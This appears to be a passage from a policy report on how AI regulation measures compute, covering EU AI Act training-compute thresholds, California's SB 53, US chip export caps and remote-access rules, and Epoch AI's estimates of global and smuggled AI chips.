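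| Small experiments that teach the staff what works | 2 × 10^24 | No |
| Training a separate model that scores answers | 5 × 10^23 | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | 1 × 10^23 | No |

The developer would report 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, although its chips performed 5.9 × 10^25.

The compute used to generate synthetic training data counts toward the total only if the data aren't publicly accessible. The Commission excludes public synthetic text because developers may be unable to tell it from other text on the internet. But this means that the developer in the example could post its 10 trillion tokens online before training and take 8 × 10^24 FLOP off the total, with no effect on what the model can do. Erben and colleagues would instead count the compute only if the data depend on the current state of the model in training. Their test would include text that the model writes for itself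 as it learns, but not a dataset that any developer could reuse. That seems closer to the purpose of the law, though harder for an outsider to check.

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts toward the cumulative total, because it took 100 to find those 10. Compute used in a failed data-generation experiment doesn't count if the developer discards the results. A developer near the threshold therefore has a reason to call its rejected samples a failed experiment.

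**Reinforcement learning.** A model makes many attempts at a task, the attempts are scored, and training reinforces those that score well. The guidelines' annex on counting doesn't list this separately, but its rules on private data and parameter updates imply that both the attempts and the training count. Reinforcement learning used to add little compute. Erben and colleagues put the supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 405B, a large model from 2024, at about 1 percent of its pre-training compute. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, used about 20 percent of its total compute after pre-training. The same share would raise the invented model's total from 3.6 × 10^25 to 4.5 × 10^25. Under the study's proposal, developers would not have to track in detail activities that together make up less than 20 percent of the total, a level R1 had already reached.

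In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". The teacher's own training compute doesn't count toward the student's total. Suppose the invented model writes 5 trillion tokens for a student with 40 billion parameters. Writing them takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training the student on them takes 1.2 × 10^24, so the student's total is 5.2 × 10^24, about half the trigger. The student may still have learned much of what its teacher can do, though the teacher's total is 3.6 × 10^25. Counting the teacher's training in full would be no better, because it would put every student of this teacher over the trigger, however weak. The Commission has to rely on its power to designate for strong students below the trigger.

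When a developer combines the weights of several models, the compute used to train each of them counts toward the total. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would therefore produce a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the 10^25 threshold. Erben and colleagues object that merging doesn't raise capability in proportion to the added compute, so the rule may discourage a useful technique.

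### Changes after release

If the original developer keeps training a model after release, the European Commission treats it as the same model and adds the new compute to its total. A model released at 8 × 10^24 FLOP exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold if its developer later uses another 3 × 10^24 FLOP to update it.

Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the invented model, that is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. The Commission chose a relative cutoff because the same modification takes more compute on a bigger model, and it concedes that few modifications reach the cutoff today.

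Read literally, the rule also lets modifications accumulate. Three companies could improve the hypothetical model in turn, each adding just under a third of the compute already used to train it. The final version would have taken about 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train in total, and none of the three would have become responsible for it.

A third may not be the right order of magnitude either. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning a small model on synthetic data, using about 2 percent of its original compute, raised its score on a standard set of school mathematics problems from 45 to 68 percent. The gain was in a narrow skill, and small models trained this way seem to lack the flexible reasoning of larger ones, but a dangerous skill can also be narrow.

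### Who checks the figure

Under the EU AI Act, developers calculate the cumulative training compute of their own models. They report it to the AI Office to two significant figures and describe how they got the number, whereas in Iran inspectors weighed the uranium themselves.

Erben and colleagues list ways to check a reported compute figure. Cloud companies have records of how many chips a customer used and for how long. Regulators could keep a register of large clusters and their owners, and protect employees who expose false figures. They could also look for models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute. Erben and colleagues doubt that anyone could verify reported compute comprehensively without new laws or international agreements, and they find it unclear what legal authority the Commission has over cloud providers' data.

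The study also recommends notification in stages, starting when the developer has decided how many chips to commit, typically three or four weeks before training. The developer would report more fully when training ended and again when the model was final. The early notice gives the regulator time to prepare but gives it little information about risk, because there is no model to examine yet.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with informal talks called technical compliance dialogues. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European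 Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models, while others went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### California's definition

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, defining a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

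California's statute names reinforcement learning and later training, while the EU leaves them to guidelines that don't bind the courts. It counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer can't avoid the law by changing the type of arithmetic. But its definition doesn't mention synthetic data, distillation or a permitted margin of error. It also has no equivalent of the one-third rule, so it is somewhat unclear how the law treats a company that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's very large model.

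The Californian law places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a smaller company can cross the compute threshold and have lighter duties. The hypothetical model, at 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, would be a systemic-risk model under the EU AI Act but would fall below the Californian threshold.

### How well compute tracks capability

Compute has some advantages as a measure. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and large totals cost so much that the rule mostly affects rich companies. Models with more training compute are also generally better at predicting the next token, as shown in a chart of 231 language models that Erben and colleagues reproduce. Compute predicts average scores across many tests fairly well too.

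Cumulative training compute predicts a model's general capability much better than it predicts a particular skill, which is often what a regulator worries about. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, but Article 51 doesn't count that compute because it is used after training.

A more serious problem is how fast algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP when EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023 would take about 5 × 10^22 FLOP (10^25 ÷ 6^3) in December 2026. That is less than the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission's guidelines begin to treat a model as general-purpose. Extending an average over three years is crude, but even a threefold yearly gain would reduce the figure to about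 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high, but that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

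If Kaplan counts operations roughly as California does, most of Anthropic's 2026 models aren't frontier models under Senate Bill 53. His remark about public estimates also weakens one of the study's proposed checks, which is to look for models that perform too well for their declared compute. This check will flag developers with better algorithms as well as developers that underreport compute, and a regulator can't tell them apart from outside.

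### Moving the line

Erben and colleagues advised raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They argued that a threshold of 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator with limited staff should focus on the newest models. They also mentioned the option of tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of its size, so that it adjusts automatically.

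The number of models above the threshold supports them. According to the study, a threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified more than 30 above 10^25 FLOP, though it had to estimate the compute of many of them. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months.

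France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who warns about the technology's dangers, also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the AI Act itself. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three, so the procedure allows at most about two changes a year. The Commission has not yet made any. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026),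 but in April Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update. The amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed other rules but left the existing duties for general-purpose models in force, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

It is unclear whether the guidelines also changed that month. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. But the contents it describes match the text dated 18 July 2025 on the European Commission's official download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), so "18 July 2026" seems more likely to be a mistake in the year than the date of a revision.

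Whether raising the threshold to 10^26 would be an improvement depends on its purpose. If it is meant to catch every model with a given dangerous capability, it has to fall as algorithms improve, by a factor of six a year on Ho's estimate. The usual reply is that a threshold only has to select models for evaluators to examine more closely, and need not measure danger itself. On this view, the threshold should rise with the frontier. The Act's wording is consistent with this, since "high-impact" means comparable to the most advanced models of the day.

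This reply is a good defense of having a compute threshold, but Kaplan's statement weakens it as a defense of setting the threshold at 10^26. A threshold that high would have missed some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026, which are the models it is meant to identify. A threshold of 10^25 includes many models that turn out to be harmless, and their developers must still submit a notification and do a risk assessment. But for a threshold that triggers scrutiny, missing a model is a worse mistake than including a harmless one, because the regulator may not hear of the missed model until it is on sale. That is a reason to keep the threshold low and make it easier for outdated models to leave the category. If the Commission raises the threshold anyway, it will have to find out about efficient models and designate them one by one.

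## American caps on the AI chips a country may hold

In January 2025, the Biden administration in its last days published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the AI computing power that most countries could buy. The rule would have counted chips, whereas the EU and California count the operations used to train a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, would have tracked purchases against the caps.

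BIS sorted countries into three groups, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Eighteen allies could import as many chips as they liked. China and about 20 other countries under American arms embargoes could expect BIS to refuse a license, as could companies headquartered there. Every other country got an allocation of chips.

### Total processing performance

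BIS measures a chip's computing power as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the product is the same. Multiplying by the bit length means a chip's rating doesn't depend on which number format its maker quotes.

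The Diffusion Rule set its allocations in TPP alone. Like a count in H100-equivalents, this adjusts for faster chips, but it ignores memory. The H200, a later Nvidia chip, has the same TPP as the H100 but exchanges data with its memory faster, which makes it better at running large models. When BIS relaxed its policy on chip sales to China in January 2026, it set a ceiling on memory bandwidth as well as a ceiling of 21,000 TPP per chip, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

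### Chips outside the national cap

The default national allocation was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. A government that made security commitments to the United States could get up to twice as much. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes two channels that bypassed the allocation, an exemption for small orders and a scheme for approved data-center operators. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gives most of the limits in H100s.

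| Channel | Limit in TPP | Limit in H100s | Counted against the national allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per recipient per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | No |
| Default national allocation | 790 million | 50,000 | Yes |
| National allocation with a government agreement | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | Yes |
| Operator approved for a particular country | About 5.06 billion | 320,000 | No |
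| Operator approved worldwide | 7% of the company's controlled chips in any one capped country | Depends on the company | No |

Under the small-order exemption, ten companies that each bought the maximum every year for three years would have received 807 million TPP, more than the whole national allocation.

Approved operators could receive even more chips. In BIS's own example, a company's chips count against the host country's allocation until BIS approves the company. Its new chips then count against a separate allocation for that company in that country. A country with three such operators could have received 960,000 H100s on top of its 50,000. The cap therefore applied mainly to chips held by operators that BIS had not approved, and a country's total had no fixed upper limit.

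To get approval, an operator had to meet requirements on ownership, staff, supply chains and cybersecurity, including the strictest American government standard for unclassified cloud services. Operators with worldwide approval also had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. BIS used the national cap to push large buyers into a scheme where it could set the terms.

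### A budget for shipments

The national caps were three-year budgets for additional chips, although the Bureau of Industry and Security called them "installed base" allocations, which suggests a limit on a stock. The bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that exports and reexports would count against the caps from 1 January 2025, and PolicyRisk gives the period as 2025 through 2027. Neither account provides any credit for chips that a country retires.

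A country that had 30,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and then used its full allocation of 50,000 could hold 80,000 chips, but BIS would count only 50,000 because its count excludes the older ones. The count can also overstate a country's stock. If a country with no chips imported 50,000 in the first year and retired a tenth of its remaining chips in each of the next two, it would have 40,500 left. A limit on the stock would let it buy 9,500 replacements, but the Diffusion Rule's budget would not.

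Over three years this makes a modest difference, since most chips last longer than that, but the difference would have grown if the scheme had continued. BIS set no allocations for later periods. If it had renewed the same allocation every three years, a country would have added about 16,700 H100s a year. With a tenth of the stock retiring each year, its holdings would eventually have leveled off at 16,700 ÷ 0.1 = 167,000 chips, more than three times the figure in the rule.

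Because the count leaves out retirements, BIS could add up its own licenses without sending anyone to confirm that a company had scrapped its old machines, and nobody could gain from a loose definition of "retired". But the count is a poor measure of where chips are now, since a smuggled chip still counts against the country it was smuggled out of.

### The case for the caps and the case against

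Before 2025, American rules did not control exports to many countries, so a middleman could buy chips in one of them and pass them on to China. According to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025), BIS wanted worldwide licensing to reduce this risk. A cap on top of licensing limits how many chips can leak through any one country, even if BIS misjudges the buyers. It also gives the host government a reason to stop smuggling, since its companies can't replace smuggled chips without using up more of the country's allocation.

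The administration also wanted to keep the most advanced computing in the United States. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential not to "offshore" the technology. The 75 percent requirement for worldwide operators served this aim directly. The national cap was too high to do so by itself, because it would have kept a country from training many frontier models at once but still let it train one. A cluster of 50,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed for 100 days would perform about 1.7 × 10^26 operations, which is above California's threshold for a frontier model.

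The caps also applied to friendly countries. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members, including Poland and Portugal, were not on the list of 18 allies. A Polish company could still have rented computing power from a data center in Germany, which had no cap, so the rule restricted where Poland's computing took place more than how much of it Polish companies could use. Renting abroad may not satisfy a government that wants data centers in its own country.

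Capped buyers might also have turned to other suppliers. How much this mattered depended on whether Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, had enough chips to sell. When the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the Diffusion Rule, it still tried to discourage such purchases. BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

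The rule also imposed an administrative burden. The rule and its explanation ran to almost 49,000 words in the official text reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). In many data centers, one company owns the chips, another owns the building and a third handles security. The chip owner had to apply for approval, identify the other companies and perhaps obtain written assurances from them.

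The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the end of the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) reports that BIS said the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged diplomatic relations. BIS had only announced its plan and stopped enforcement, although Crowell & Moring called this a formal rescission. It repealed the regulations 18 months later in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that nobody ever enforced them. BIS therefore never had to turn away a shipment because a country had used up its allocation.

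### The draft of March 2026

In March 2026 reporters obtained a draft of a possible replacement. It set its steps by the size of an installation, with no total for a country. The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, which carries Reuters' account, describes them:

- Fewer than 1,000 chips might still need a license. To be exempt, the exporter would have to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have to run software that prevents anyone from linking them into a larger cluster.
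- For up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would have to give assurances to Washington.
- Installations of up to 200,000 chips might also require visits from American export officials.
- From 200,000 chips, the foreign government might have to invest in American AI data centers or give security guarantees.

Tom's Hardware identifies the chips as Nvidia GB300s. An installation of 1,000 GB300s has much more computing power than one of 1,000 H100s.

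The draft resembled the EU's compute threshold more than the Diffusion Rule, because each step added conditions but none stopped a country from acquiring more chips. Meeting those conditions might have been expensive. The United Arab Emirates, for example, had agreed to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, thought the draft could help keep chips from being diverted to China. But he called its licensing requirements too broad and said they raised concerns that the administration would use them as leverage over allies.

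The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, and none of the steps took effect. Eastland (2026) reports in *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* that a government website recorded the withdrawal without giving a reason, and that an official called the discussions preliminary.

### Renting instead of buying

All these schemes assign a chip to the country or company that has it. But a developer can train a model on chips it rents over the internet. Suppose a data center in Malaysia holds 20,000 H100s and rents 15,000 of them to a Chinese developer. An inventory would show 20,000 chips in Malaysia and none in China. Running the rented chips at 40 percent of peak speed, the developer could still perform about 5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, five times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

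Something like this seems to have happened on a large scale. As BIS tightened its controls on sales to China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of advanced AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those chips probably went on to China illegally, but renting such chips to Chinese companies looked lawful. BIS had advised that a company selling computing capacity was not exporting anything, because it shipped no goods, software or technology to the customer.

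The Diffusion Rule would have indirectly limited how many chips a country could rent out, by capping how many it could hold. But allied countries had no cap, and approved operators elsewhere had large allocations of their own.

### The rule of November 2026

The BIS rule that repealed the Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and directly restricts rented computing. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts 12 million TPP at about 750 H100s. That is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let a single recipient import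 each year as a small order.

The rule restricts the supply of "significant" computing power but doesn't separately define the word. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says BIS appears to mean anything above 12 million TPP, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the same interpretation. The ambiguity matters for data centers that were already serving Chinese companies, because those that provide a "significant volume" must obtain a license, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027 to continue.

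The threshold applies to the chips that restricted companies can use, whatever the size of the data center. It covers one site or several "linked" sites that share work and resources, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a cluster between two connected buildings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that it is less clear whether an operator has to add up the chips used by different customers. If three unrelated Chinese companies rented 400 H100s each, each would have about 6.3 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they would have 19 million.

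TPP measures how fast the rented chips can work, not how long a customer keeps them. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s for a year and, at 40 percent of peak speed, perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, almost enough to reach the EU threshold, without putting its supplier over the American threshold of 12 million TPP. A customer that rented 10,000 H100s for a single day would put its supplier far over the American threshold but perform only about 3.5 × 10^23 operations. A limit on chip-hours would handle these cases more sensibly, but it would require records of use as well as capacity.

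A customer could also rent 750 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, each of which would see only its own share. Using the chips together to train one model might make the sites "linked", but separate jobs, such as answering users' questions, would not need a link.

Rented capacity stops counting toward the cap when the contract ends, much sooner than a chip wears out, and it can start counting just as quickly. BIS therefore treats a change of use as a new transfer. If a data center imports chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs a license even though the chips have not moved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in the original export.

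The one exempt use is commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that users see. A data center may supply Chinese companies with any amount of computing for these systems if the exporter reports the arrangement. BIS requires that the computing be used "exclusively" for this purpose, so someone has to keep checking what software the customer runs.

BIS relies on chip suppliers and data centers to do most of the checking on their own customers. Suppliers must find out how a foreign data center screens its customers, including how it checks who owns them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Without this presumption, suppliers would have little reason to ask. The requirement extends to the customers' own customers, since a Singaporean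 company might rent the chips and train a model on behalf of a Chinese one.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies. BIS will decide on these licenses without the numerical allocations of 2025. The repeal also removed the Diffusion Rule's export control on the weights of advanced closed models.

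BIS may lack the legal power to enforce all of this. It says a 2023 rule already barred exports for a Chinese company that remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. But a Chinese company could rent 40,000 chips in a center with 100,000 and stay below half. BIS had earlier backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to regulate renting out computing power, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale considers it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule.

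## Counting the world's AI chips

Governments publish no count of the world's AI chips, so a regulator who wanted to limit the stock would have to start from private estimates. The most detailed published ones are in *AI Chip Sales*, a database that the research group Epoch AI builds from company accounts, analysts' reports and news stories. The database's methods and possible errors show how well people outside the industry can currently measure installed compute.

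### From revenue to chips

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI computing power but doesn't regularly publish how many chips it ships. It does publish its revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to get from one to the other:

1. Take Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware for a quarter.
2. Divide it among chip models, using what the company tells investors about its sales.
3. Divide each model's revenue by an estimated average price.

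In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Epoch estimates the price of the usual version at $33,000 to $42,000, so Nvidia shipped roughly 260,000 to 330,000 of them.

Epoch has less information about other companies. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them through Broadcom, so Epoch estimates Google's payments from Broadcom's accounts and the chips' price from the cost of their parts. Epoch relies on analysts' estimates for Huawei and is least sure about Amazon. Cambricon, a small Chinese firm, is the easiest case because its annual report gives the number of chips it sold in 2025 (117,436).

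In most of Epoch's 90 percent ranges, the top is about twice the bottom. In the fisheries formula, that corresponds to a σ of about 0.21, slightly more uncertain than the 0.179 for mackerel. Errors in separate estimates partly cancel, so the world total is probably better known than the figure for any one chip. However, every omission lowers the total, and Epoch leaves out several smaller product lines, including Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, which it thinks make up less than 10 percent of the stock.

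Outsiders could check Epoch's model when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed the company's shipments through October 2025, excluding China. Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells, while Epoch had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The totals differ by only 2 percent, but a Blackwell is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so Epoch's estimate of computing power was about 7 percent too low. Epoch suspects that it assigned too much revenue to the older chips or set the Blackwell price too high. The estimate is good for one made entirely from outside the company, though outsiders also have better data on Nvidia than on other chipmakers.

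Epoch converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its specified number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 times the H100's speed, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

### Sold, installed and growing

By the end of 2025, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but not all of them were running, because new chips have to go into servers and the servers into data centers. If that takes three months, about 16 million were running by then, and if it takes six months, about 12 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A law that limited "installed" chips without defining the word would leave up to 8 million H100-equivalents in dispute.

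The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to an October 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. It grew about sixfold in 2023. There are signs that growth has slowed further, but Epoch AI doesn't find them statistically significant.

These growth rates are for additions to the stock. The stock itself tripled in 2025, and a November 2026 analysis by Epoch found that it had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If it also grows 2.6-fold in 2026, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. At that rate, an inventory that takes a year to complete would count less than half the chips that exist when regulators use it.

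### Whose chips, and where

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, use Epoch's data to estimate how many chips a treaty's inspectors could find. They start from 20.2 million "frontier AI chips" worldwide and group them by owner.

| Owner | Chips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Companies in China, as a group | 1.12 million | 6% |
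| Everyone else | 3.36 million | 17% |

The last two rows together cover the roughly 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI's data don't trace to an owner. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, so a regulator could learn about most of the stock by getting accurate figures from those five companies.

These "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5 percent of the world's computing power, which fits 1.12 million out of 20.2 million. The 1.12 million can't be a count of physical chips, because China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 alone, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The H20 is a slow chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules, and all 1.5 million add up to only about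 224,000 H100-equivalents. The two units are easy to confuse because the number of physical chips sold by late 2025 was also about 20 million.

Chips in the last row of the table aren't necessarily missing. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists their owners as smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and businesses that buy their own hardware. One owner is CoreWeave, a well-known company with 850 megawatts of data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million chips, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for.

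A remainder like this is easily distorted by errors, because it is a small difference between large estimates. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Epoch found it had not subtracted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. The mistake had added about a million H100-equivalents to the category and to the world total, which is as much as Koopmanschap and Barten believe to be unaccounted for altogether.

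Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had identified the facilities for only 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips, or about 3 million. At least 12.7 million chips therefore had a known owner but no identified location. Epoch had looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. Google and Microsoft presumably know where their own chips are.

The 15 percent figure is also out of date. Epoch expanded its search in September 2026, and its *AI data centers* now puts its coverage at 44 percent of global AI compute, across 86 sites. Coverage nearly tripled within months, even though the stock was growing fast, because a small research group put more work into searching satellite images, permits and company announcements. A government that could require companies to disclose the addresses ought to find a much larger share.

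### How small a site can be found

Koopmanschap and Barten also examined how detection depends on the size of a data center. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant, which looks out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square meters. The smaller the site, the more it looks like an ordinary building.

| H100s at the site | Power | Appearance | Data centers this size or larger |
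|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling plant | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-meter container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

They conclude that observers can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by satellite, and that detection gets much harder below that. The evidence for this cutoff comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centers in satellite images. It recognized every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller sites, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

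Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single open-source analysis. It shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts, but not how small a site a better program or an intelligence agency could find. We also can't conclude much about the range between 3 and 10 megawatts from only four misses.

The cutoff depends on power and cooling, so its value in H100-equivalents will rise. Leading chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site built two years after another of the same power would have about twice the computing power but look the same from above.

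Even 10,000 H100s, running at 40 percent of peak speed for 100 days, would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Satellites can help check declarations about the largest clusters, but they can't check compliance with a rule about small ones, such as the 16-chip threshold in one treaty draft.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

Records list the wrong owner and location for smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's stock and about a third of China's.

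Epoch averaged the results of two approaches. One starts from indictments and news reports, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales that number up to account for undiscovered cases. The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is discovered, which Epoch puts anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. Before any discount for false allegations or for chips that never reached China, 300,000 alleged chips imply a total of 375,000 if the share is 80 percent and 3 million if it is 10 percent. The other approach multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells.

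| Approach | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged diversions, scaled up | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Dealers times sales per dealer | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Other researchers have reached similar figures. A ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (range 194,000 to 1.3 million). For 2024 alone, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips (range 20,000 to 800,000). It relied partly on a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, and CNAS (2025) called those data patchy and probably unreliable. The agreement between the estimates is weaker support than it seems, because ChinaTalk's estimate builds on the CNAS figure and Epoch's count of dealers borrows the CNAS method.

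Customs records offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It also estimates from customs and production data that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China. Adding the median smuggling estimate to the legal purchases gives (1.12 + 0.66) ÷ 20.2, or about 9 percent, which is close to the 10 percent estimate.

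Smuggling hardly affects a count of the world's chips, since Nvidia's revenue includes smuggled chips too, but it matters a great deal for a national limit. Epoch estimates that China had between 1.4 and 2.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which official sales account for only 1.1 million.

### What an official count would need

A law needs a unit that still makes sense when chip designs change. Chips now often work with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, where they once used 32-bit ones, so a limit expressed in one format can become obsolete. For most chips, the choice between 8-bit and 16-bit speed makes little difference. One exception is Cambricon's main chip, which counts as 0.26 H100s on the 8-bit figure that Epoch uses but 0.35 on the 16-bit figure given in other reports. Switching to the 16-bit figure would raise the company's total by a third.

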